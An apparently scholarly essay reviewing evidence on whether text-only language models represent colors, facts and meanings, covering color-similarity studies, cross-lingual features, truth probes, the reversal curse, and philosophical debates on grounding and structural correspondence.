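In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models directly to rate the similarity of pairs of colors from 0 to 1. The colors were given as hex codes, another notation for RGB codes. The average ratings for 14 colors correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for GPT-4 and above 0.6 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When the researchers used GPT-4's ratings to place similar colors close together, the colors formed the familiar color wheel.

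GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, so its result is weak evidence about text-only models. Marjieh and colleagues argue that the images do not explain its advantage. GPT-4 beat the average of the other two models by 0.15 for color, but also by 0.16 for musical pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants, which pictures do not show. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on averages over small sets of stimuli. The models may also have seen the human color ratings in their training text, because the ratings come from a classic experiment that later works reprinted. The researchers collected new data only for pitch and consonants.

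*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) uses similarity ratings of 93 colors from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness. A high correlation between a model's similarities and people's might mean only that the model groups reds with reds and blues with blues, so the study adds a stricter test that hides the color labels. An algorithm receives two tables of similarities, one from people and one from a model, and looks for the pairing of colors that makes the tables agree best. The matching rate is the share of colors that the algorithm pairs with themselves. Random pairing would give a rate of 1 in 93, or about 1%.

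| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (trained on images too) | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's ratings match those of people with typical vision far better than color-blind people's ratings do, despite color-blind people's lifelong experience of seeing. The text-only GPT-3.5 does worse than the CIELAB formula on correlation and only slightly better on matching. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in size and was also trained on images, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites suggestive evidence from vision research, a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, came closest to human color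 judgments.

Marjieh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name 330 Munsell colors in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 distinguished the two blues in Russian, most often answering *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33. Russian speakers most often answered *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. GPT-4 received the same color codes in both languages, so the category it chose depended on the language of the question, as it does for people.

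### People born blind

People blind from birth also learn color words without seeing colors. Marjieh and colleagues take their results to support earlier findings that such people can have a rich understanding of color through language, and Abdou and colleagues also cite studies of blind people's color knowledge. Neither team tested blind people, so the comparison depends on the studies they cite.

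The comparison with blind people shows that a model's grasp of color relations needs no special explanation. If a blind person can learn from conversation and reading that orange lies between red and yellow, a large collection of text presumably contains that information. The comparison also casts doubt on whether thinking about colors requires color constancy. A person born blind has none, yet few would deny that she can think that snow is white. Burge can answer that she perceives snow by touch as a body with a surface, so she has something to attribute the color to. A text-only model has no perceptual categories of that kind.

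### Color constancy proper

The light a white shirt reflects is much more orange by candlelight than at noon, but people see the shirt as white both times. This is because the visual system separates the effect of the surface from the effect of the lighting, as it does with black and white paper.

Little of that variation reaches a text-only model, because writers' own color constancy has already separated the colors of objects from the effects of lighting. Someone describing the dinner will write "white shirt" even if the candlelight tinted the shirt.

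Abdou and colleagues computed CIELAB distances for one fixed light, the standard illuminant C, which approximates daylight. A hex code specifies the light coming from a screen, so it involves no illuminated surface. Because the illumination never changes, the fits to CIELAB cannot show constancy.

Writers sometimes describe how a thing looks rather than what color it is. "Her coat looked orange under the streetlight" could describe an orange coat or a white one, which is the kind of ambiguity Burge asks for. "The snow looked blue at dusk" is easier to interpret because the reader knows that snow is white. A researcher could train a probe for color on ordinary sentences, then apply it to the word "coat" later in the story, after a clue such as how the coat looks in daylight the next morning.

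Patel and Pavlick's set-up would allow a numerical test of color constancy. Suppose a camera records a sheet of white paper under a warm lamp as (240, 180, 120) and a piece of card beside it as (120, 90, 60). By itself, the card's code is a brown. But each of its numbers is half the paper's, so the card is gray, at least if the codes are roughly proportional to the light. A model that answered "brown" for the card's code alone and "gray" once it also had the paper's code would be correcting for the light. The rotated space comes close to this test, since all the codes change together and the model has to work out the change from examples. But those examples come with color names, which the eye doesn't receive. None of the studies here ran the lamp test.

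### What a fit to CIELAB measures

Latitude would be the same if nobody had ever measured it. CIELAB coordinates depend on human observers. To compute lightness, for example, one takes the light from a surface, weights it by the sensitivity of an average eye to get Y, and divides by the value Yₙ for a white surface in the same light. Except for very dark surfaces, the formula is then

L* = 116 · ∛(Y/Yₙ) − 16

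A surface that reflects 5% of the light has an L* of about 27, one that reflects 18% has about 50, and one that reflects 44% has about 72. The two steps are nearly equal in L*, although the second adds twice as much light. L* uses a cube root because people judge such steps to be about equal. Loyola and colleagues note that the smallest color difference people notice under controlled conditions is a distance, or ΔE, of about 2.3.

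Hue also depends on the observer and the light. Two dyes can reflect quite different mixtures of wavelengths and still have the same CIELAB coordinates under one lamp, because the eye reduces every mixture to three signals. Under another lamp they may no longer match. CIELAB thus describes how surfaces look to a standard observer in a given light, and does so imperfectly, since its matching rate with human ratings is 4.3%.

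When a model's activations fit CIELAB, the fit may come from speakers' responses to color rather than from the surfaces themselves. People find orange similar to red, so they write about the two in similar ways, and the model ends up with similar states for the two words. The distal property in this chain would be a fact about human color vision. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* similarly warns that an internal structure can match the world only because it matches something else, such as the way people use words, and that this second match may explain the model's behavior.

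A defender can reply that this gets colors wrong. On a view that goes back at least to John Locke, a thing is red because it is disposed to look a certain way to people, so a map of human color responses is a map of the colors. A weaker version says only that the relations among colors are part of our color concepts, whatever colors are. Someone who thought orange lay between green and blue would hardly have the concept of orange. If that is right, a model whose states reproduce these relations meets some of the requirements for thinking about color. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue along these lines that studies of color and direction show the structure that some theories of representation require.

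The weaker version seems right, but distances between colors alone don't determine which point in the color space is red, because a rotated copy of the space has the same distances. The rotation control illustrates this, since GPT-3 did just as well when "red" stood for the code of some other color.

The defender can also cite Kawakita and colleagues' matching test. Human color space is asymmetric (pure yellow is much lighter than pure blue, for instance), so a rotated copy fits the original badly. With the labels hidden, the algorithm still paired 85 of GPT-4's 93 colors with the right human ones. Relations that detailed may be enough to determine which color is which, at least among the colors. But GPT-4 had been trained on images and was given hex codes. For the text-only GPT-3.5, the algorithm paired only 11 colors correctly.

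### Color on the five tests

The color results do poorly on the baseline test. FastText is competitive with the early models, and in three of the five recent text-only models, the input token embeddings fit CIELAB better than any later layer. GPT-3's color naming has no such baseline, although a program that copies the nearest listed name would be easy to run.

The best evidence on invariance comes from translation. Loyola and colleagues' 2026 study compared models' layouts of the same colors described in different languages, on the same scale from 0 to 1. In the text-only models, agreement between languages was 0.60 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. It also fell in PaliGemma 2, from 0.56 to 0.34, even though that model was trained on images. The agreement at layer 0 may partly reflect shared spellings, since the Portuguese descriptions include "navy". Abdou and colleagues'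 controlled contexts were good experimental practice, but they don't test invariance because they held the wording fixed.

None of these studies ran a contrast test. Researchers could build one from the many English phrases that use the same color word for quite different colors. Red hair is closer to orange than a red car is, white wine is pale yellow, and red cabbage is purple. If a probe fitted on ordinary color words reads the same red from "red hair" and "red cabbage", it is detecting the word rather than the color.

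Nobody has run the use test either, which would mean editing a color state and checking how the output changes. GPT-3's performance in the rotated space shows that its answers depend on relations among colors, but it doesn't show which activations carry those relations.

The rotation comes closest to a separation test, and in it GPT-3 followed the relations between colors rather than the published table of codes. That result does not separate colors from the way people write about them. A researcher could test for that difference with things whose usual color writers leave out because everyone knows it. Most sheep are white, for example, but "black sheep" is the familiar phrase, so a model that followed the phrases would put sheep at the dark end of the lightness axis, L*.

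## The same content in different wordings and languages

Loyola and colleagues found that text-only models' arrangements of colors are less similar across languages in the last layer than in the first. Researchers who compared whole sentences and questions found the most agreement in the middle layers. Some of them also edited an internal state in one language to see whether the output changed in another.

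### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be text-only, since Anthropic's Claude models accept images, but these prompts contained only text.

The researchers rewrote the activations as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary, much as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays. They call these entries features and label each by the passages in which it is active. Some features respond to smallness, some to a request for an opposite, and others to the language of the text. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three.

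They then made three edits:

1. They suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym of "small", in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one.
2. They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.
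3. They replaced the features that track the language. The model gave the same answer in another language.

The first edit worked only when the new features were about four times as strong as in an ordinary synonym prompt. Unlike Chen and colleagues' edits to cities, which mostly ruined the output, these edits made the model produce a specific, appropriate word. That is good evidence that the model uses the same code for all three languages.

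To see how common such sharing is, the researchers ran paragraphs on many topics through the model along with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of texts, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. If 300 features are active in each text and 100 are active in both, the overlap is 100/500, or 0.2. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and either English or French. A Claude model wrote the translations, so they may be closer to the originals than human translations would be.

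### Sentences, sums and who sold the cake

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested four models trained only on text: Llama-2 and Llama-3, whose main training language is English, Baichuan-2, whose main training language is Chinese, and BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages. They ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through each model and compared the activations at the last token. In the middle layers, the activations for a sentence and its translation were clearly more alike than those for unrelated sentences. This is an easy test because unrelated sentences usually differ in topic, so activations that recorded only the topic would also pass.

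Another of their experiments is much stricter. They paired English sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that lists the seller, the recipient and the thing sold. Then they swapped the two names in the notation, so that Evelyn became the seller. Both versions contain the same words, so comparing averaged word vectors couldn't show which one fits the sentence. The activations for the sentence were still closer to those for the correct version, though BLOOM did little better than chance. The work on cities and colors lacks this kind of contrast test.

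Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in sums. The activations for "5+3" were more like those for "two plus six" than like those for sums with a different value. They then had Llama-2 and Llama-3 complete equations such as "4=1+", where the answer is 3. They took the difference between the activations that precede "two" and "three" in English phrases, and used it to push the activations at the plus sign toward 2. At the best strength, the models wrote "2+1" in more than 90% of 846 cases, which keeps the equation true. If the push had affected only the choice of digit, they would have written "2" and left the equation false.

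The shared code is closer to some languages than to others. While Llama-3 processed Chinese text, Wu and colleagues converted the activations of its earlier layers, as well as the last, into probabilities for the next token. Between layers 17 and 31, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. So the form of the code depends on the mixture of languages in training. That doesn't settle what the code represents, because on Burge's account, perceivers too can represent one property in many different ways.

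### Facts learned in one direction

Language models can fail to recall a fact when a prompt reverses the order in which they learned it, which is evidence against invariance. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, continued the training of GPT-3 and Llama, both text-only, on sentences about invented celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers paired the names and descriptions at random. For some celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others, the description did. When given a description that had always come second, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

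The model seems to have learned which words follow the person's name, rather than the fact that this person directed this film. If it had stored that fact, it should be able to name the film when given the person and the person when given the film.

Later work traces much of the failure to left-to-right training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a text-only model trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. Further training with a new method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts occur rarely in text and a rare fact may never appear in both orders. Its remedy is to train on each text twice,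 once forward and once backward, with names left intact.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a sentence isn't always valid. "Daphne is a director" doesn't make "Daphne" the right answer to every question about directors. In the celebrity experiment, however, each description fitted only one person, so the reversed questions were fair.

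The experiment tests what a model stores in its weights during training. A model can usually reverse a fact that appears in its prompt, so the activations for a sentence may encode the relation even when the weights store it in only one direction. The experiment still weakens the evidence from familiar cases, because a model that treats Istanbul and Constantinople alike may have learned to get from each name to the other separately, without linking both names to one city.

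### Rewording the question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. The models always chose the most probable token, so their answers didn't vary by chance. The table shows the share of questions for which paraphrases led to conflicting results, such as one correct and one incorrect answer.

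| Model | Trained on images too | TruthfulQA (factual questions) | GSM8K (school math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion weights | no | 41% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | no | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | no | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 28% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 21% | 15% |

The largest Qwen model gave conflicting results about a third as often as the smallest on math, but only somewhat less often on factual questions. Letting a model write out its reasoning first also reduced the conflicts but did not eliminate them.

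Average accuracy hides most of this. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the math questions correctly in their original wording and 89.7% on average across wordings.

Some of the conflicts may come from the paraphrases themselves. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, they agreed that 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five paraphrases, about 18% of the questions (1 − 0.96⁵) would have at least one faulty paraphrase. That is close to GPT-4.1's conflict rates, though a faulty paraphrase won't always change the answer. Faghih and colleagues also report that a stricter check left their conclusions unchanged. Conflict rates of 30% and more are much harder to explain this way.

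A low rate of conflicting results can also be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Llama 3.1 had conflicting results only 4% of the time, but it gave no answer to about 95% of the questions.

Models often answered correctly under at least one wording, and Faghih and colleagues infer that the knowledge is present but unreliably retrieved. But more attempts also mean more lucky guesses. In a further experiment, models paraphrased each SimpleQA question themselves before answering. This mainly made GPT-3.5 answer more often. Its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

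These paraphrases were not written to cause errors, but *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program trained to find ones that make a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer wrongly. The program also caused errors in larger and stronger models, much as an adversary exposed weaknesses in chess networks that did not show up in ordinary games.

Changing the language has similar effects. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compiles 60,000 facts in 12 languages to study why models trained mostly on English can often give a fact in English but not in other languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compares repeated answers across languages in two text-only models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 30B-A3B, and two also trained on images, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. It calls their factual behavior across languages "systematically unstable".

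Agreement between languages is a poor measure by itself, because a model that makes the same mistakes in both languages gets a perfect score. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) instead takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and calculates the share that the model also judges correctly in translation. With true-or-false claims, a model that guessed in the second language would still get about half of them right, so only scores well above 50% are informative.

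All these studies measure answers, and inconsistent answers needn't mean that the underlying states differ, as with the taxi network's compression scores. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) found that consistency drops at a particular layer, and reported promising results from replacing activations while the model runs. If this repair works reliably, the model must already contain most of what it needs to answer correctly.

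### What a truth probe reads

Probes for truth give a more direct test, because researchers fit them to activations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two earlier methods that use a model's activations to tell whether it treats a statement as true. They found that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways" on LLaMA 30b, a text-only model. For example, classifiers trained on statements without the word "not" failed on statements that contained it.

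Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found which layers this failure occurs in. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model tuned as an assistant. They fitted a linear probe at each layer to true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Their score, the AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, so a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

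The probe was almost perfect on ordinary statements from the fourth layer on. In layers 4 to 10, however, it scored about 0 on negated statements, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The same kind of probe worked on both types of statement in the middle layers.

A score near 0 requires a systematic cause, and word association would be one. Let a be +1 if the city and the country go together, as Paris and France do, and −1 if they don't. Let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The statement is true when a × p is +1. A probe that reads only a will look like a perfect truth probe on ordinary statements, where p is always +1. On negated statements it will always be wrong, rating "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Australia" as false.

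As with a black disc in Othello, a linear probe cannot compute the product of a and p. If a linear probe fitted only on ordinary statements also works on negated ones, the network itself must have combined a and p. So Llama's early layers seem to track the association between city and country, and its middle layers whether the statement is true. This is closer to a separation test than anything in the research on city coordinates, although it tests only the effect of one small word.

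*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a lenient standard. Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of layer explains at least part of the disagreement. They also found limits in the later layers. Truth became readable in much later layers for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and probes fitted on simple facts carried over less well to tasks with more steps.

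### Counting the characters in a line

So far, the content that stays the same has been a fact or a meaning. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied a state that also stays the same across wordings but concerns only the text. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width.

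If lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one has 42, the model should start a new line when the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, but not when it is "tin". The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn how many characters each one has and add them up since the last line break.

A linear probe on activations after the second layer predicts this running count with an R² of 0.985. The average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. Deleting these dimensions hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the state for 42 characters with the average state for another count could change whether the model started a new line.

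The model can also miscount. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a point from which a new line of code is counted. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the line, the parts of the network that normally draw on the last line break also drew on "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of 180 other pairs of characters had moderate effects, but a few, mainly pairs used in code, were as disruptive. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion. In both cases, a rule that usually works fails when its cue is misleading.

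Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count stays the same when the wording changes but the length doesn't, changes when one letter is added, affects the output, and can be wrong. The model may have learned partly from images, but the skill doesn't require them. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found the skill in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights and was trained only on text.

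The count tracks a property of the string. The tokens determine it completely, just as the moves in Othello determine the board, because a fixed table converts tokens into characters. One could argue that characters are still distal, because the model's input identifies tokens and not spellings. But even then they are text, so a state can pass the invariance, contrast and use tests without representing anything the text is about.

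### What sameness across wordings can show

Invariance still helps show what a state encodes. If an edit derived from an English prompt also correctly changes the answers in French and Chinese, the edited state can't be a record of the letters in "small" or of English sentences alone. Similarly, if a state is the same after two move orders that reach one board, or two routes that reach one corner, it does not encode which order or route was taken.

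But a state that isn't tied to one string might still encode how a group of expressions is used. Translators choose "petit" for "small" because French speakers use it much as English speakers use "small", with equivalent nouns and in contrast with the equivalent of "big". A model that learned only these patterns of use would be likely to have the same state for both words. Translators change the tokens but try to preserve the use, so both readings predict the results from Claude and Llama.

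The same point holds for names of things that don't exist. A model could well have one state for "Santa Claus", "Father Christmas" and the French "Père Noël", and an edit to that state might carry over from English to French as smoothly as the edit from "small" to "hot". Santa Claus doesn't exist, so the state can't be tracking his location. A defender can fairly reply that a thought about Santa Claus is still a representation. But then the shared state shows at most that the names share a meaning, and only other evidence could show that a state is connected to a thing.

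More convincing evidence would come from names that refer to the same thing but are used differently, such as Istanbul and Constantinople. The Falkland Islands offer an example across languages. Spanish speakers call them the Islas Malvinas, and Argentine writers describe them as part of Argentina, while British writers describe them as a British territory. The islands lie at about 52 degrees south. A state built from the words that usually appear near each name would tend to place the Falklands too far north, toward Britain, and the Malvinas nearer to Argentina's average latitude of about 35 degrees south. If one probe read about 52 degrees south from both names, each in text of its own language, the state would have stayed the same despite changes in both wording and use.

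## Whether these structures are about the world or about text

Suppose a probe did read 52 degrees south from both "Falkland Islands" and "Islas Malvinas". A skeptic could still deny that the model's state is about the islands, since a system that has only received text seems to have nothing connecting its states to them. A better probe would not resolve this, because the answer depends on what makes any state about one thing rather than another, and philosophers disagree about that.

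### An octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the skeptic's argument its best-known form in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one speaker in the other's place. Its replies may sound sensible, but it has had no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus can't learn what the messages mean, and that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

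Bender and Koller also expected the speaker to notice the octopus, because it would have no useful answer if asked how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often reply plausibly to such questions, and in their version of the story the speakers may never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. That leaves Bender and Koller's claim that even flawless replies would mean nothing to the octopus, which no test of its replies could refute.

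The octopus overhears only two people, whereas a large language model learns from text that must include many explanations of what coconuts and catapults are. But the extra text may not help. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in which a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols, however thick the dictionary is.

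Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong view on whether the octopus represents the catapult. They suggest that a capable enough listener could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, but concede that there is little direct evidence that language models do this.

### Matching structures are easy to find

Another reply to the skeptic is that the dictionary as a whole has a structure that matches the world. According to structural-correspondence theories, a set of inner states represents a set of things partly because the relations among the states have the same pattern as the relations among the things, even if the two kinds of relation differ. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighboring spots strongly excite one another, so the pattern of excitation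 matches which spots are close together. In some models of route planning, the brain finds the shortest way to a goal by running through this pattern while the rat stays still.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that language models have enough structure of this sort for a limited kind of reference. Some of his main evidence is that programs can line up the word vectors of two languages by their geometry and read off a bilingual dictionary, without any examples of translated words. He argues that this would be impossible if the vectors held only relations within each language. He calls this weak reference, as opposed to strong reference to the world itself, because the vectors match another representation of the world, such as another language, images or recordings of brain activity.

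The dictionary result doesn't seem to establish even that much. English and French speakers use their words in similar patterns, so vectors that recorded only those patterns would line up too.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem with relying on structure alone. If any relation counts, then any collection with the right number of members has whatever structure one likes. Three states, two of them close together, can be matched with any three things by declaring two of those things "close". Søgaard replies that a language model doesn't leave this much freedom. The relation inside it is fixed (he uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and the relations outside it must be ones that people recognize, such as distance in space or time.

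This rules out the teapot, but different recognizable structures can still have the same shape. Goldstein and Levinstein, who count structure as evidence of representation, grant that several networks of physical properties could stand in the same relations, in which case structure would not show which of them a state refers to. With a text-only model, one of the candidates is always a pattern in text. Barenholtz's word vectors, which contain only such patterns, already place most towns in roughly the right part of the world.

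### Two conditions on a match

The philosopher Iwan Williams addresses this competition in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He accepts that structures inside a model can match cities or colors, but argues that what matters is whether the model exploits the match. Following Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he divides this requirement into two conditions.

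For an inner structure to represent something, processing has to be causally sensitive to that structure. If neurons differed slightly in color and their shades happened to match something in a person's surroundings, the shades would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. In a language model, it is not enough that editing an internal state changes the decade the model gives for a song or the country it gives for a city. The match with the world lies in the relations between states, so the processing has to respond to those relations.

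Williams finds a hint of this in experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They gave language models prompts that named the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a vector to its state that changed its leading answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". They then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, which led to "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. Often the edit only moved the capital up the list of likely answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. But if one step takes many countries to their capitals, the model is using a relation between states. Williams says this reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

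Success also has to depend on the match. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could, by chance, mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog might even use the distances in its brain to direct its tongue. But it would catch just as many flies if the asteroids were arranged differently, so the match with the asteroids doesn't explain its success.

Søgaard thinks language models already meet both conditions. He cites studies in which models did better on later tasks the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of a knowledge base. But better training would probably produce both the closer match and the higher scores, even if neither caused the other.

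The taxi network trained on random walks is a stronger candidate for representing the world, because its steps from state to state follow the streets, and its predictions would fail if they didn't. However, the legal sequences of turns have exactly the same structure as the streets, so this match can't show whether the network represents the streets or only the sequences. Ordinary text is different, because people can write false things about a country.

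### If Poland moved its capital

Williams's main example is about what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and nobody retrains the model. News of the move spreads slowly, so most people still write "Warsaw" after "the capital city of Poland is", and so does the model. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer about Poland, but it is as good a prediction of the next word as it was before the move.

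Further training on new text would not correct the model. Say that 95 of every 100 new sentences still end in "Warsaw" and the other 5 in "Kraków". Training reduces the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives "Warsaw" 95% and "Kraków" 5% has an average loss of

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 ≈ 0.20

A model that has the facts right and gives "Kraków" 95% has an average loss of

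0.95 × 3.00 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.85

Next-word training would therefore push the better-informed model back toward the error.

According to Williams, a system's history determines what it is trying to do. Frogs have kept the habit of snapping at small black flying things because those things were usually flies, which are food. Their task is therefore to catch food, and a frog that swallows something with no food value has failed. For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Next-word training reinforces probable continuations whether or not they are true. Training on people's ratings is different, because raters prefer some answers for being true. On this view, answering "Warsaw" after the move is a success for a base model but a failure for an assistant.

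But we can't tell from the task how the model carries it out. A base model could use facts to produce probable text. For instance, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capitals and then introduce errors. It could also rely only on associations between the names of countries and cities. Only the first method would exploit a match with the world.

### Adjusting each match separately

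To tell the two apart, Williams proposes to strengthen each match separately and compare the effects. His description is general, but for capitals the experiment could go like this:

1. Choose a layer in which the states for countries and cities seem to encode which city belongs to which country.
2. Define two target layouts. In one, each country is paired with its capital. In the other, it is paired with the city that occurs with it most often in text. The layouts differ for countries such as Australia, where Sydney probably gets more mentions than Canberra, and Nigeria, where Lagos probably gets more than Abuja.
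3. Move the activations closer to the first layout and measure the model's performance. Then start again and move them closer to the second.
4. Repeat the procedure, moving the activations away from each layout in turn.

If the model uses the match between its structures and the world, improving that match should help its performance more, and worsening it should do more harm. The measure of performance has to fit the training, so a base model should be judged by how probable its output is as text, and an assistant trained on ratings by whether its answers are true.

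The result could depend on the choice of test sentences. The next word is probably "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", but "Sydney" after "We flew to Australia and landed in". Williams asks for performance across the range of relevant contexts, but researchers would have to agree on which contexts are relevant.

If the true capitals won, a defender of the textual reading could still say that the model exploits a finer pattern in text, namely which city follows the words "the capital of". That pattern gives the right answer for nearly every country. The experiment can therefore show that a model relies on more than how often two names appear together. It can't rule out every pattern of use unless it includes facts that most writers get wrong and the model gets right, as a well-informed model would have done with Poland's capital after the move.

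Chen and colleagues pushed the model's internal states for cities toward and away from the cities' true locations, but they adjusted only the match with the map. Williams objects that they needed to do the same for a rival structure, such as co-occurrence between words. The objection is strong, because pushing Tokyo's state away from Japan's location probably also pushes it away from the words that go with Japan, and the damage to the model's answers doesn't show which of these mattered. Williams also objects that they scored base models by truth, but this matters less here because the true answer to which country Tokyo is in is also the probable one.

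Barenholtz's article vectors could supply the rival layout for cities. They misplace many towns by thousands of kilometers, so the two targets would be far enough apart to compare. Researchers would also have to make the two adjustments the same size.

### Where a standard of error could come from

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a representation, unlike something that merely correlates with the world, can be wrong, and that it needs a function to be wrong. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, but by itself it can't be wrong. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution kept them for that. Those cells misrepresent when they respond to an illusory edge, such as the edges of the triangle people see in a well-known drawing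 that contains no triangle.

On their view, training can give a model's states functions of this kind. For example, judges compare pairs of answers from a model that already follows instructions and mark the more truthful one, and training raises the probability of the marked answers. Inner states that help produce true answers survive training because they do so, and they thereby acquire the function of tracking the facts. An assistant that sometimes makes things up can still have such states, just as a heart that beats irregularly still has the function of pumping blood.

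Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning, whereas Harnad thought that symbols get their meaning from the senses. Connecting the word "dog" to pictures of dogs links one set of vectors to another, but it leaves open what either set is about.

In 2024, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure such as rating answers made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Rating answers is not what makes language models impressive, since they can do most of the same things without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output doesn't determine whether a system's inner states have meaning, because some simple organisms have meaningful inner states and a complicated system can produce impressive output without any.

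The reply works, but it may not cover every domain. Coelho Mollo and Millière add in a note that ratings give states this function at least in the domains where training emphasized accuracy. Raters may often check which city is the capital of France, but they can rarely check how far Rigel lies from the celestial equator. So states for capitals could be about the world even if states for stars, learned in the same way from the same text, are not.

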